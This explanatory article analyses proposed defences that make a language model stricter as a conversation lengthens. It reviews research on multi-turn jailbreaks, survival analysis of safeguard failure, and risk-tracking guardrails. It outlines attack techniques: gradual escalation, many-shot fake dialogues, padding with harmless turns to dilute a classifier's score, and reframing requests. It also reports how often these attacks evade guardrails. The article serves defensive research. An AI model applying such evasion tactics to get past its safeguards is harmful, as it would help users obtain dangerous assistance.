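# Time-based defences against jailbreaks: making a model stricter as a conversation lengthens

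## What does it mean to tighten a model's safeguards as a conversation lengthens?

Time-based defences against jailbreaks are proposed safeguards that make a language model stricter the longer an interaction runs. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or fraud. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. A time-based defence would track a conversation's length and, as it grows, make the model refuse more readily or choose its words less randomly.

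"Time" here means the length of a single conversation. Research on jailbreaks also uses the word for the months over which attacks evolve. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a detector built from one month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, as new attacks came into use. Retraining the detector is the remedy for that drift, but it has no bearing on whether turn 30 of a conversation deserves more suspicion than turn 1.

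### Turns, context and refusals

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. At each turn the software feeds the model the conversation so far and the new message, up to a limit called the context window, which Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes as the most text a model can remember at one time. Earlier turns therefore shape later replies. A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak that exploits this over several turns. An attacker might ask about the history of a poison, then how chemists of the period recognised it, and only then how they made it, so that no single message has to look alarming. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *THRD* that the model's own answers also help the attack, because each partial concession becomes part of the text from which the model writes its next reply.

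A refusal can come from the model itself. During training, developers reward the model for declining harmful requests until it is likely to decline them. They don't set a numerical threshold for how harmful a request must be, so they have none to adjust afterwards. A refusal can also come from a separate classifier, often called a guardrail, which scores the conversation for risk and blocks it if the score is too high. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such guardrails, distinguishes those that act on the user's input, during generation and on the finished output. Some consider the whole dialogue history as well as the latest message.

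Piet and colleagues point out that developers can update a separate classifier far more often than the model it protects, whose safety training often lags months behind the newest attacks. A classifier also suits a time-based defence because it already produces a score, and a schedule can move the cut-off for that score.

### The two schedules

Let *t* be the number of turns so far. The proposal consists of two schedules, which a developer could use together or separately:

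- a refusal threshold that rises with *t*;
- a sampling temperature that falls with *t*.

The refusal threshold is the standard a request must meet to get an answer. Sampling temperature sets how randomly the model chooses each token; near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one. Lowering the temperature is meant to make a model whose most likely reply is a refusal less likely to depart from that refusal by chance. Consistent with this aim, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that models keep their refusals less often as temperature rises.

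As an invented example, suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system refuses any request that scores above a cut-off *c*. The cut-off starts at 0.80 and drops by 0.01 each turn, so at turn *t* it is *c*(*t*) = 0.80 − 0.01(*t* − 1). The temperature starts at 1.00 and drops by 0.02 each turn.

| Turn | Cut-off: refuse above | Temperature | Request with risk 0.60 | Request with risk 0.75 |
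|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Answered | Answered |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.82 | Answered | Refused |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.42 | Refused | Refused |

The system answers a request at turn 1 but refuses the same request, with the same score, at turn 30. A cut-off that falls in a straight line like this also needs a minimum. Without one, it would reach zero at turn 81, and the system would refuse any request with even a trace of risk. A developer could instead hold the cut-off steady for twenty turns and then drop it in one step, or end the conversation at a fixed turn.

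The table may be confusing because the refusal threshold has gone up while the number in the second column has gone down. Many papers use "threshold" for the risk score above which a system refuses, so a stricter system has a *lower* threshold. Ma and colleagues, for example, start from a risk rating of 1 to 5, adjust it for the history of the conversation and refuse when the result exceeds 3.5. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) blocks a request when its conversation scores 0.7 or more. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) instead scores safety and halts the conversation when the score falls to the threshold or below, so raising the threshold makes the system stricter. Anyone comparing such systems has to check what the score measures before interpreting a "higher" or "lower" threshold. In the invented example, scoring safety as 1 minus risk would turn the falling cut-offs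 into cut-offs that rise from 0.20 to 0.29 to 0.49.

### Where the proposal comes from

The earliest explicit statement of the two schedules appears to be from May 2026. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) suggests in a single sentence that a system could monitor attack time and raise the model's refusal threshold or lower its temperature as it increases. Topol presented the paper at a workshop on trustworthy language processing, described the work as preliminary, and did not test the suggestion in it.

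Topol's experiment supports this idea less than one might expect. Topol sent each of 60 harmful prompts, word for word, up to ten times to three small open models, stopping at the first jailbreak. So *t* counted repeated tries of one prompt, not turns in a developing conversation. Topol then estimated the hazard, the probability that the safeguard fails at a given try if it has held until then. The hazard fell over successive tries for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and stayed roughly constant for the Llama and Qwen models. A schedule that tightens with *t* makes most sense when the hazard rises. As another defence, Topol suggests monitoring more closely or resetting the context during the period of highest risk, which for Phi-3 Mini would mean concentrating on the first six tries.

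Other proposals are related to this idea. Corll cites a 2025 proposal on the forum LessWrong for a two-threshold system, but its thresholds don't depend on the length of the conversation, and a second language model judges the responses. In the attack study *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) suggests capping the length of conversations and periodically repeating the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but tests neither.

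No one appears to have published an experiment in which either control was tightened by conversation length alone and the effect on attackers or ordinary users was measured. The case for and against the schedules therefore rests on indirect evidence from defences that respond to signs of risk, and from measurements of how models behave in long conversations or at different temperatures.

### Choosing a clock

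A schedule that uses Topol's *t* needs something to count. Turns are the natural choice because they are simple to log and visible to the user. But a turn can be three words or thirty pages, so an attacker can fit an entire fake dialogue into one message. In this many-shot attack, the user supplies a long run of question-and-answer pairs for the model to continue. If the schedule counts turns, the whole attack takes place at turn 1, when the schedule is most lenient. Corll mentions a filter that flags any message with more than three such pairs.

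Measuring the conversation's length in tokens would account for the full size of that message. But a pasted lease or a few thousand lines of code would also move an ordinary user to the strict end of the schedule before the conversation could drift.

Elapsed time is a worse measure of a conversation's length than the number of turns, because it mostly depends on how fast someone types. A person who leaves the window open over lunch comes back to a stricter model, while an automated attack may get through thirty turns in a few minutes.

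Counting refused requests comes closer to measuring what a defender wants to know. Ma and colleagues use an extreme version, in which the system refuses everything for the rest of the conversation after one refusal. When they switched that feature off, the success rate of an automated multi-turn attack on a Llama model rose from 1.59% to 5.15%, which suggests that some attacks recover after a first refusal. But mistakes in deciding what to refuse also make the count wrong. The same team found that its risk assessor tended to react to single words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A few false refusals (refusals of legitimate requests) like this would make the system stricter with a programmer for no reason.

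The refusal count can also stay at zero throughout a harmful conversation if the system checks only single turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes conversations in which every turn falls below the alarm level when inspected alone, and the harm lies in the combination.

Researchers who measure "time to jailbreak" have used still other units, and their figures do not convert into one another:

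- *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) counts the different attack strategies tried before one works.
- Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many responses a model must generate before an unsafe one appears.
- Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, do count turns, but the failure they wait for is a wrong answer under pressure from the user, which is not a jailbreak.

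A developer could not use a danger point of "six" from one of these studies in a schedule measured in turns.

### Length-based and risk-based rules

Refusals, unlike turns, tokens or elapsed time, depend on what the user has said. A length-based rule tightens with any of those last three, whatever the conversation contains, while a risk-based rule tightens as signs of harmful intent build up. Nearly all the published systems are risk-based. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, track how far a conversation has drifted from its opening purpose, how much sensitive information it has gathered and whether the model's refusals are weakening. When the combined score passes a fixed threshold, the system can issue a warning or switch to a stricter policy. They also note that production systems often use simpler devices, such as ending a session after repeated violations.

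The two kinds of rule can have the same arithmetic. Lowering a cut-off by 0.01 a turn has the same effect as leaving it alone and adding 0.01 a turn to every risk score. But the rules differ in what causes the change, and in a long, mostly harmless conversation they can have opposite effects. Corll's formula, for example, takes the score of the most suspicious turn and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious, with extra points for certain patterns. If one turn in a four-turn conversation looks suspicious and scores 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.41. If the conversation has forty turns, the total is about 0.31. The thirty-six additional harmless turns lower the risk score, whereas a length-based rule would have made the system stricter.

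*HRGuard* (2026), a filter for manipulative conversations, likewise uses a decay factor, 0.85 by default, to discount accumulated suspicion. If the factor is applied once a turn, suspicion from a given turn keeps about a fifth of its original weight ten turns later.

That leniency suits a user who makes one odd remark in a long work session, but an attacker can exploit it. Of the 54 attacks that Corll's system missed, 15 opened with harmless turns that diluted the share of suspicious ones. Perhaps the best argument for a length-based rule is that such padding would not loosen it.

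However, lowering the cut-off as a conversation lengthens helps only with requests that already look somewhat suspicious. A request that a classifier scores at 0.05 passes whether the cut-off is 0.80 or 0.51. Corll's pattern-matching caught none of the attacks in two further datasets because their wording was innocuous throughout. When a lower cut-off does catch more attacks, it also refuses legitimate requests with similar scores.

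The two approaches can also be combined. Li and colleagues built a monitor that uses the turn number and features of the conversation, such as shifts in topic, to estimate the chance of failure within the next two turns. It raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that went wrong, and at some point in 19% of those that did not. A similar monitor for jailbreaks would give length as much weight as the data justified.

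However, test data can make a conversation's length seem a better sign of an attack than it is. Mishra and colleagues examined CoSafe, a collection of conversations in which every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so a rule that only counts turns would separate the two groups perfectly. In the benchmark they built, each harmful conversation is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and both have eight turns, so the same rule could not tell them apart.

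## Do models become easier to jailbreak as a conversation goes on?

An attacker who gets thirty turns with a model will succeed more often than one who gets three. A length-based rule makes the more specific assumption that a model is more likely to fail on its next turn if the conversation is already long. The evidence for this is mixed. In the longest published test, models gave far more unsafe replies late in a conversation than at the start. In other tests, nearly all the jailbreaks happened in the first two turns, and some models refused more often when given extra harmless text.

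### Cumulative risk and hazard

Let *h*(*u*) be the hazard at turn *u*, the chance that a safeguard still holding fails there. To survive *t* turns, the safeguard has to hold at every one of them, so the probability of survival is a product:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *h*(*u*)), for *u* = 1 to *t*

The cumulative risk is 1 − *S*(*t*), the probability of at least one failure by turn *t*. It cannot fall as the conversation gets longer, because each new turn multiplies *S* by a number no greater than 1. The hazard can rise, fall or stay level.

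Suppose the hazard is 3% at every turn. Then *S*(10) = 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so 26% of attacks have succeeded by turn 10. By turn 30 the figure is 60%. It rises because the attacker has had twenty more tries, even though the hazard is the same at turn 30 as at turn 1. Someone who saw only the two percentages might wrongly conclude that the model's defences had worn down.

The same problem affects published comparisons. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% of the time with five, and suggests that long interactions erode the model's defences. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). If some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, five independent tries would succeed less often than that on average, which leaves room for the chance of success to rise with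 each turn. The two totals therefore can't show whether defences erode. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found that fixing the number of turns, retries and strategies changed the ranking of attacks, so a success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker could do.

### Why a measured hazard can fall

Differences between requests can also make a model look *safer* over time. For example, in a set of 200 harmful requests, half might be easy to jailbreak, with a hazard of 30% at every turn, and half hard, with a hazard of 1%. The table shows how many have not been jailbroken by the start of each turn, and the hazard a researcher would measure by pooling the two groups.

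| Turn | Easy requests left | Hard requests left | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 70 | 99 | 13.0% |
| 5 | 24 | 96 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 4 | 91 | 2.2% |

The easy requests were jailbroken early, which left only the hard ones, but no individual request became safer. This selection effect could explain the falling hazard that Topol measured for Phi-3 Mini over repeated tries. It could even hide a real increase, if each request became slightly easier to jailbreak while the easiest ones dropped out.

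*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives evidence that requests differ in this way. For a single task, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as it would with a constant hazard. Averaged over many tasks, this chance shrinks much more slowly, because a few tasks have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Earlier research on repeated jailbreak attempts had found the same slow average decline. Those attempts were independent, so nothing could build up from one to the next.

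### When attacks succeed

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) recorded the round in which each jailbreak occurred. An automated attacker pursued five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each pairing of goal and model. Three of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak in round 1, and another did in round 2, after the attacker presented the request as a training exercise. The other eleven produced no jailbreak. The measured hazard was therefore 20% in round 1, 8% in round 2 and zero after that. In those eleven conversations, the models' refusals became firmer in the later rounds.

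The estimate of zero is imprecise because there were so few conversations. The eleven survivors went through 88 further rounds, and in up to three of these the attacker refused to write an attack. Even if the rounds were independent, no successes in 85 attacks would be compatible with a hazard of about 3.5% a round. A hazard of 3% would break 60% of conversations by turn 30.

The attacker model may also have weakened as the conversation went on. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages, and in trial runs of up to 30 turns, after about turn 15 it began to drop its goal and thank the other model for its insights. A shorter turn limit and a firmer instruction reduced the problem for the main experiment. But if the attacker was still distracted by round 9, the other model's resistance in that round isn't directly comparable with its resistance in round 1.

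*PsychJail* (2026) also found that attacks succeeded early, at a mean turn of 1.20 to 1.37 depending on the model, but it rewarded the attacker for early success.

*Helpful to a Fault* applies survival analysis to agents, models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks. The experiment covered 44 harmful tasks, each in four wordings. For each wording, an automated attacker could try up to ten strategies of up to ten turns each. The table shows how fully the agent carried out the harmful task, scored from 0 to 100.

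| Agent | Single prompt | Up to 5 strategies | Up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

Multi-turn attacks scored higher than single prompts against every agent, but the gain combines the effects of splitting the task into steps, responding to refusals and keeping the best score from several strategies. Going from five strategies to ten added only three to five points, as one would expect if the attacker had already succeeded at the easier tasks. The extra strategies added new attempts without lengthening any conversation, so these results can't be used to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds at a given turn if it hasn't already.

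### Conversations of fifty replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer tests in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A safety classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

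For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message, producing a tree of 2,048 possible dialogues, and repeated this ten times for each model and request. For long conversations, they sampled 2,500 per model and request. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
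| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

This is the strongest published evidence that safety declines over a long conversation, but it doesn't show a rising hazard, which is the chance that a conversation that has been safe so far turns unsafe at the next reply. The researchers continued each conversation after its first unsafe reply and counted the later replies too. A conversation that failed at the third reply and never recovered would therefore add an unsafe reply at every later depth. The table shows how common unsafe replies were at each depth, but a developer setting a schedule needs to know the hazard.

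A rough hazard can be calculated by assuming that no conversation recovers after its first unsafe reply. For Llama and the medical request, the drop in safe replies from 100% to 43% over five replies would then imply a hazard of about 16% per reply, and the drop from 43% to 22% over the next 45 would imply about 1.5%. Real conversations can recover, so these are not estimates of the true hazard, but they show how the hazard can fall to about a tenth of its early level while the share of unsafe replies keeps growing.

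Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to length alone, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all grew together. They found that the simulated user's messages tended to become milder over the conversation, according to the same classifier, while the model's replies got worse, so the harmfulness of the latest message can't explain the decline by itself. But a mild message can still pursue a harmful goal, and the increasingly hostile context may have affected the classifier's labels.

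One possible cause is the influence of the model's own earlier replies. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeated their previous behaviour across a series of related questions, many of them harmful. After refusing a question, three open models refused the next one about 90% of the time. After answering a question, they answered the next one 67% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. If earlier replies had no influence, the chance of a refusal would be the same in both cases.

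Those rates can produce a decline without any rise in hazard. If a model refuses 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer, and its first reply is a refusal, its chance of refusing is 90% at the second reply, 78% at the sixth and 77% at the fifty-first. The hazard, which is the chance that it gives way after a refusal, stays at 10% throughout. Fixed rates like these reproduce the steep early decline, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Salmani and Lewis tested kept getting worse after the sixth reply.

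Simhi and colleagues may have overestimated the influence of earlier replies. They placed similar questions next to each other, so a model may have refused two in a row partly because both were equally harmful. The effect weakened when they shuffled the topics, but shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions.

### Wrong answers under pressure

Li and colleagues carried out the largest survival analysis of conversations with language models, covering 36,951 turns and nine models. They asked 700 factual and academic questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, and then challenged that answer up to eight times. Each challenge followed one of eight fixed templates, such as asking whether the model was sure or claiming that most people disagreed. They recorded a failure at the first wrong answer. If the model was still right after eight rounds,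 they treated the conversation as censored, meaning they knew it had lasted that long but not when it would have failed.

They also measured how far each conversation drifted. A separate program turned every user message into a vector **e**, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The drift at turn *t* was 1 − cos(**e**ₜ₋₁, **e**ₜ), which is larger when consecutive messages differ more in meaning. Cumulative drift was the sum of these values up to that turn.

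A sudden change between messages was associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o. Cumulative drift appeared to be protective, and in one statistical model, more of it was associated with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, meaning that a model becomes more robust after surviving several changes of direction.

Survivorship bias is a simpler explanation. Cumulative drift can only grow, and with eight fixed templates it grows in much the same way in every conversation. If the analysis adds up drift only until the model fails, a conversation that lasts eight rounds will have a higher total than one that fails in round 2 simply because it has more rounds. Li and colleagues argue that the effect is real because it appears in two kinds of statistical model. But both use the same conversations, so the same bias could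 affect both.

They also report a result that seems to contradict the protective effect. Conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift lasted a median of 4.2 rounds, against 7.8 or more for the low-risk group. Survivorship bias can't explain this, because it would make high-drift conversations seem to last longer. The "high-risk" median also varies from 4.1 to 4.6 rounds depending on the statistical model, so the groups may reflect each model's overall prediction of risk rather than drift alone. Until someone resolves the contradiction, developers have no good reason to relax or tighten a safeguard as drift accumulates.

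Li and colleagues also say the risk accelerates in the later rounds. Their evidence is that one family of statistical models predicted failures better towards the end. One of these models had a prediction error of exactly zero at round 8, which looks more like a result of the eight-round limit than a finding about language models.

Their risk monitor is more useful because it doesn't depend on why the risk changes. It calculates the chance of failure within two turns as 1 − *S*(*t* + 2)/*S*(*t*). In a test on 140 recorded conversations, 88 of which failed, it gave alerts in 76% of the failing conversations, typically two turns before the failure, and in 19% of the others. A simpler alarm that responded only to drift caught 62% and gave false alerts in 32%.

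Most of those test conversations failed, which makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If only one conversation in a hundred failed, a monitor with the same two rates would be wrong in about 96% of the conversations it flagged.

### The same request in a longer conversation

To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to keep the request the same and change only the text around it. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this. It gave agents a fixed set of harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler, such as random tokens, passages of fiction or encyclopaedia articles.

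When random tokens were added after the task, refusal rates changed differently across models. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens, but its refusal rate fell at 800,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and became much less likely to refuse, though the paper is inconsistent about the size of the drop. The final rate is about 10% in the abstract but half the starting rate in the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the text approached the model's context limit, then jumped.

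Fewer refusals did not mean more help with harmful tasks. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. Long filler seems to have disrupted these models generally, including their safeguards.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, added a single turn before the final request without changing the request's wording. The 60 requests were sensitive but not dangerous. They asked for a critical opinion, such as which institution of a given type deserved a particular criticism. Asking one harmless factual question first made all nine models less likely to answer, by 17.8 percentage points on average. If that held for dangerous requests, a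 little ordinary conversation would make a model safer.

A different first turn could reverse the effect. When Jordan first made a more extreme version of the request, which the model usually refused, Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. All these conversations had two turns, so a length-based rule would treat them identically. When the request was for something usable, such as instructions or code, none of the six models tested became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger request.

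*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on much longer histories, taken from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed sections of these logs to newer models and scored each new reply, then repeated the test with more of the original conversation before each section. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages of earlier conversation.

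The design has an advantage over a live conversation because the tested model's replies never entered the history, so one bad reply couldn't lead to another. The history still contained the old chatbot's replies, and Moore and colleagues adjusted statistically for how often that chatbot had already behaved in the same way. After the adjustment, each extra 100 messages still reduced discouragement of harm by about four points and increased delusional content by about four. They detected no effect on whether the model actively helped with harm, the outcome closest to a jailbreak.

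These results are good evidence that a long history can weaken a model's protective behaviour. They are weaker evidence about the effect of length itself, because the added messages came from the same troubled conversations and were not neutral. The users were also vulnerable people rather than attackers trying to defeat a safeguard.

### Which explanations would justify a length-based rule?

Jailbreaks could become more common in longer conversations for at least four reasons: the attacker gets more attempts, the context changes, the model builds on its own concessions, and its safety instructions lose influence as the text grows. These problems require different safeguards.

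If the attacker gets more attempts at a constant hazard, there is no reason to save the strictest settings for later. Because *S*(*t*) is a product, a given reduction in hazard has the same effect on it at any turn. Halving a 3% hazard for either turns 1 to 20 or turns 11 to 30 would reduce the share of successful attacks by turn 30 from 60% to about 45%, but the earlier reduction would also help against attacks that end sooner. A limit on the number of turns would cap the cumulative risk only within one conversation, since the attacker can start another.

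Conversation length could still help indicate whether a user is an attacker. If attackers made up a larger share of users at turn 30 than at turn 3, strictness at turn 30 would affect fewer legitimate users for each attack it stopped. None of these experiments measured that share.

A change in context favours a risk-based rule. Jordan's two-turn conversations moved the same model in opposite directions depending on what the first turn contained, and a turn counter can't distinguish between those conversations.

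If a model becomes easier to jailbreak because of its own earlier concessions, that favours a rule that reacts to the first concession over one that tightens as the conversation lengthens. The second kind of rule would often act too late. Salmani and Lewis saw safety begin to fall at about the second reply, when a schedule that lowers its cut-off by 0.01 a turn would only have moved from 0.80 to 0.79. It would also make the model stricter in long, harmless conversations, such as forty turns of help with a spreadsheet, which contain no harmful concession to build on. And if refusals carry over as strongly as Simhi and colleagues found, a long series of refusals makes the next one more likely.

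Only the fourth process, a loss of influence as the text grows, depends on length itself. Developers do most safety training on short exchanges, and a model may give less weight to its instructions when they are a tiny part of a very long text. Moore and colleagues' adjusted results and the fall in Grok 4 Fast's refusals are both compatible with this. But GPT-4.1-nano refused more as the filler grew and GPT-5 hardly changed, so a schedule designed for Grok 4 Fast would make GPT-4.1-nano stricter when it was already refusing more. A developer would have to measure the effect separately for each model and count tokens rather than turns, because Hadeliya and colleagues produced these changes without adding any turns. Even then, repeating the safety instructions would address the cause more directly than refusing requests at a lower level of suspicion.

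## How can a refusal threshold be raised during a conversation?

The most direct way is to lower the cut-off on a classifier's risk score as the conversation goes on. A developer could also adjust the model's internal activity, repeat its safety instructions, switch to a stricter policy or model, or have the model reason for longer before replying. A turn counter could control any of these, but the evidence on how well they work comes from risk-based defences.

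### Where a developer can set strictness

A cut-off can move only if the classifier produces a graded score. GPT-4.1, one of the detectors Zhang and colleagues compared with their system, Conf-Guard, returned only a verdict of safe or unsafe, so it had no threshold to adjust. Even with a graded score, equal changes to the cut-off can have very different effects. In THRD, Ma and colleagues' five-point scoring system, lowering the cut-off from 2.0 to 1.0 raised the share of harmless queries above it from under 20% to nearly all of them. Lowering the cut-off in equal steps might therefore change little for many turns and then make the model refuse almost everything.

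A defence can also use the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. Harmful and harmless requests tend to produce different activations, so a defence can read them and stop a reply that looks dangerous. It can also push them towards the pattern that goes with refusing, which is called steering. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposed set of defences for government chatbots, describes an earlier system called TRYLOCK, in which a small classifier sets the steering strength according to how threatening the input looks. A length-based schedule would use the turn number instead. But steering can also alter replies to harmless requests, so any side effects would probably grow as the conversation went on.

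Repeating a safety instruction is simpler, because it only adds text to the conversation. A length-based schedule would insert the instruction more often as the text grew. This would suit a model whose original instructions lose influence in a long context, but it might not help a model that hardly responded to the instruction the first time. *HRGuard* reports a test of a generic safety prompt, placed once at the start, on eight models in conversations where simulated users wanted help manipulating someone. On average, the share of conversations in which the model gave harmful help fell from 79% to 53%. For DeepSeek-v4-flash it fell from 88% to 23%, while for Llama-3.1-8B it stayed at 74%.

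A system could also switch to a stricter policy or a different model partway through. In Patil's proposed design, several models from different providers would check answers in high-risk conversations, and a person would review the hardest cases. Patil's evaluation included neither layer. A length-based version would switch at a fixed point, such as turn 20, whatever the user had asked. Users would then experience one abrupt change instead of the many small ones caused by a falling cut-off.

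There is better evidence for having the model reason more before it replies. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model to reason about the whole conversation before every answer. The model first lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then makes the strongest case that the user's intentions are harmless and the strongest case that they are harmful, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score. A score of 1 or 2 leads to a full answer, 3 to a cautious one, and 4 or 5 to a refusal.

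Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the trained model's average attack success rate was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model. Of six other defences, including a safety reminder adapted for conversations, the best had a rate of 31.4%. The trained model still complied with 93.3% of harmless but sensitive test questions. A length-based schedule would omit the trained model's reasoning at first and require it after a set turn. That would save computing time in short conversations but leave the early turns, when many attacks succeed, without the extra protection.

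### How THRD carries risk from one turn to the next

THRD needs no retraining, because it gets its judgements by prompting a language model. It uses three of them:

- a score, *R*, from 1 to 5 for the risk of the latest message;
- a verdict on whether the conversation so far is safe, based on signs such as role-play, increasingly sensitive topics and steps that build towards a harmful goal;
- a verdict on whether the model's previous reply could help the user do harm later.

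It combines them into a risk score:

*F* = *R* + Λ(*R*) × Ω

Ω measures the risk from earlier turns. It equals √(α*H*² + β*E*²), where *H* is a fixed number γ if the verdict on the history was "unsafe" and 0 otherwise, and *E* is set the same way from the verdict on the previous reply. The weights α and β set how much each verdict counts. The multiplier Λ(*R*) = 1 − (*R* − 1)/4 falls from 1 when the latest message looks harmless (*R* = 1) to 0 when it looks as dangerous as possible (*R* = 5). Earlier turns therefore count most when the latest message looks harmless, which is the situation a multi-turn attacker tries to create.

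If *F* has risen or stayed level over three successive turns, THRD adds a penalty, δ. It answers normally if the total is 2.0 or less, answers under safety constraints if it is between 2.0 and 3.5, and refuses if it is above 3.5. After one refusal, it refuses everything for the rest of the conversation.

The following example uses the published thresholds and the published formula for Λ. The other values (γ = 2, α = β = 0.5 and δ = 0.5) and the conversation are invented. A user asks about the history of a poison, then the materials its makers used, and then their method. After the second reply, both verdicts are unfavourable.

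| Turn | *R* | Λ(*R*) | Ω | *F* | Penalty | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | Normal answer |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | Constrained answer |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Refusal |

The second and third messages have the same risk score, but the third gets a refusal because of what came before it. If both verdicts had been favourable, the total at turn 3 would have been 3.5, just low enough for another constrained answer.

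Two parts of THRD respond to conversation length. The first is a side effect of the penalty, which applies when scores stay level as well as when they rise. With the invented values, a user whose messages each score 2, with no adverse verdicts, gets normal answers at turns 1 and 2 and constrained answers from turn 3 onwards. The second is a deliberate change in when THRD checks the model's replies. Early in a conversation, it checks them only when the risk scores warrant it, but in the late stage it checks them whatever the scores are. The late check doesn't change the thresholds, but it gives the system more evidence to compare with them. It runs after the user has seen the reply, so it can affect only the next turn.

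Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open models, using one attack in which several models plan together and another that explores many branches of a conversation. With THRD, the attacks succeeded 0.2% to 4.0% of the time, compared with 73% to 100% without a defence. They then removed parts of the system and repeated the planning attack on the Llama model.

| Version of THRD | Attack success rate |
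|---|---|
| Complete | 1.59% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.15% |
| Without the check on replies | 17.07% |
| Without the score for the latest message | 25.37% |
| Without the check on the history | 26.07% |
| Without the checks on history and replies | 33.30% |
| No defence | 86.7% |

Permanent refusal accounts for less than four percentage points of the protection, far less than the parts that examine content. But these attacks were not designed to defeat THRD, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks tailored to its prompts or scoring might do better.

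### What a harmless turn does to the score

Other risk-based systems also carry suspicion forward, but they treat harmless turns differently. The table compares them with a length-based rule.

| System | Effect of a suspicious turn | Effect of a harmless turn |
|---|---|---|
| Length-based rule | One step stricter | One step stricter |
| Conversational Risk Accumulation | Score can rise through drift, disclosures or weaker refusals | Earlier disclosures still count |
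| CivicShield | Trust falls quickly | Trust rises slowly |
| HRGuard | Adds points to a running total | Earlier points lose 15% of their value |

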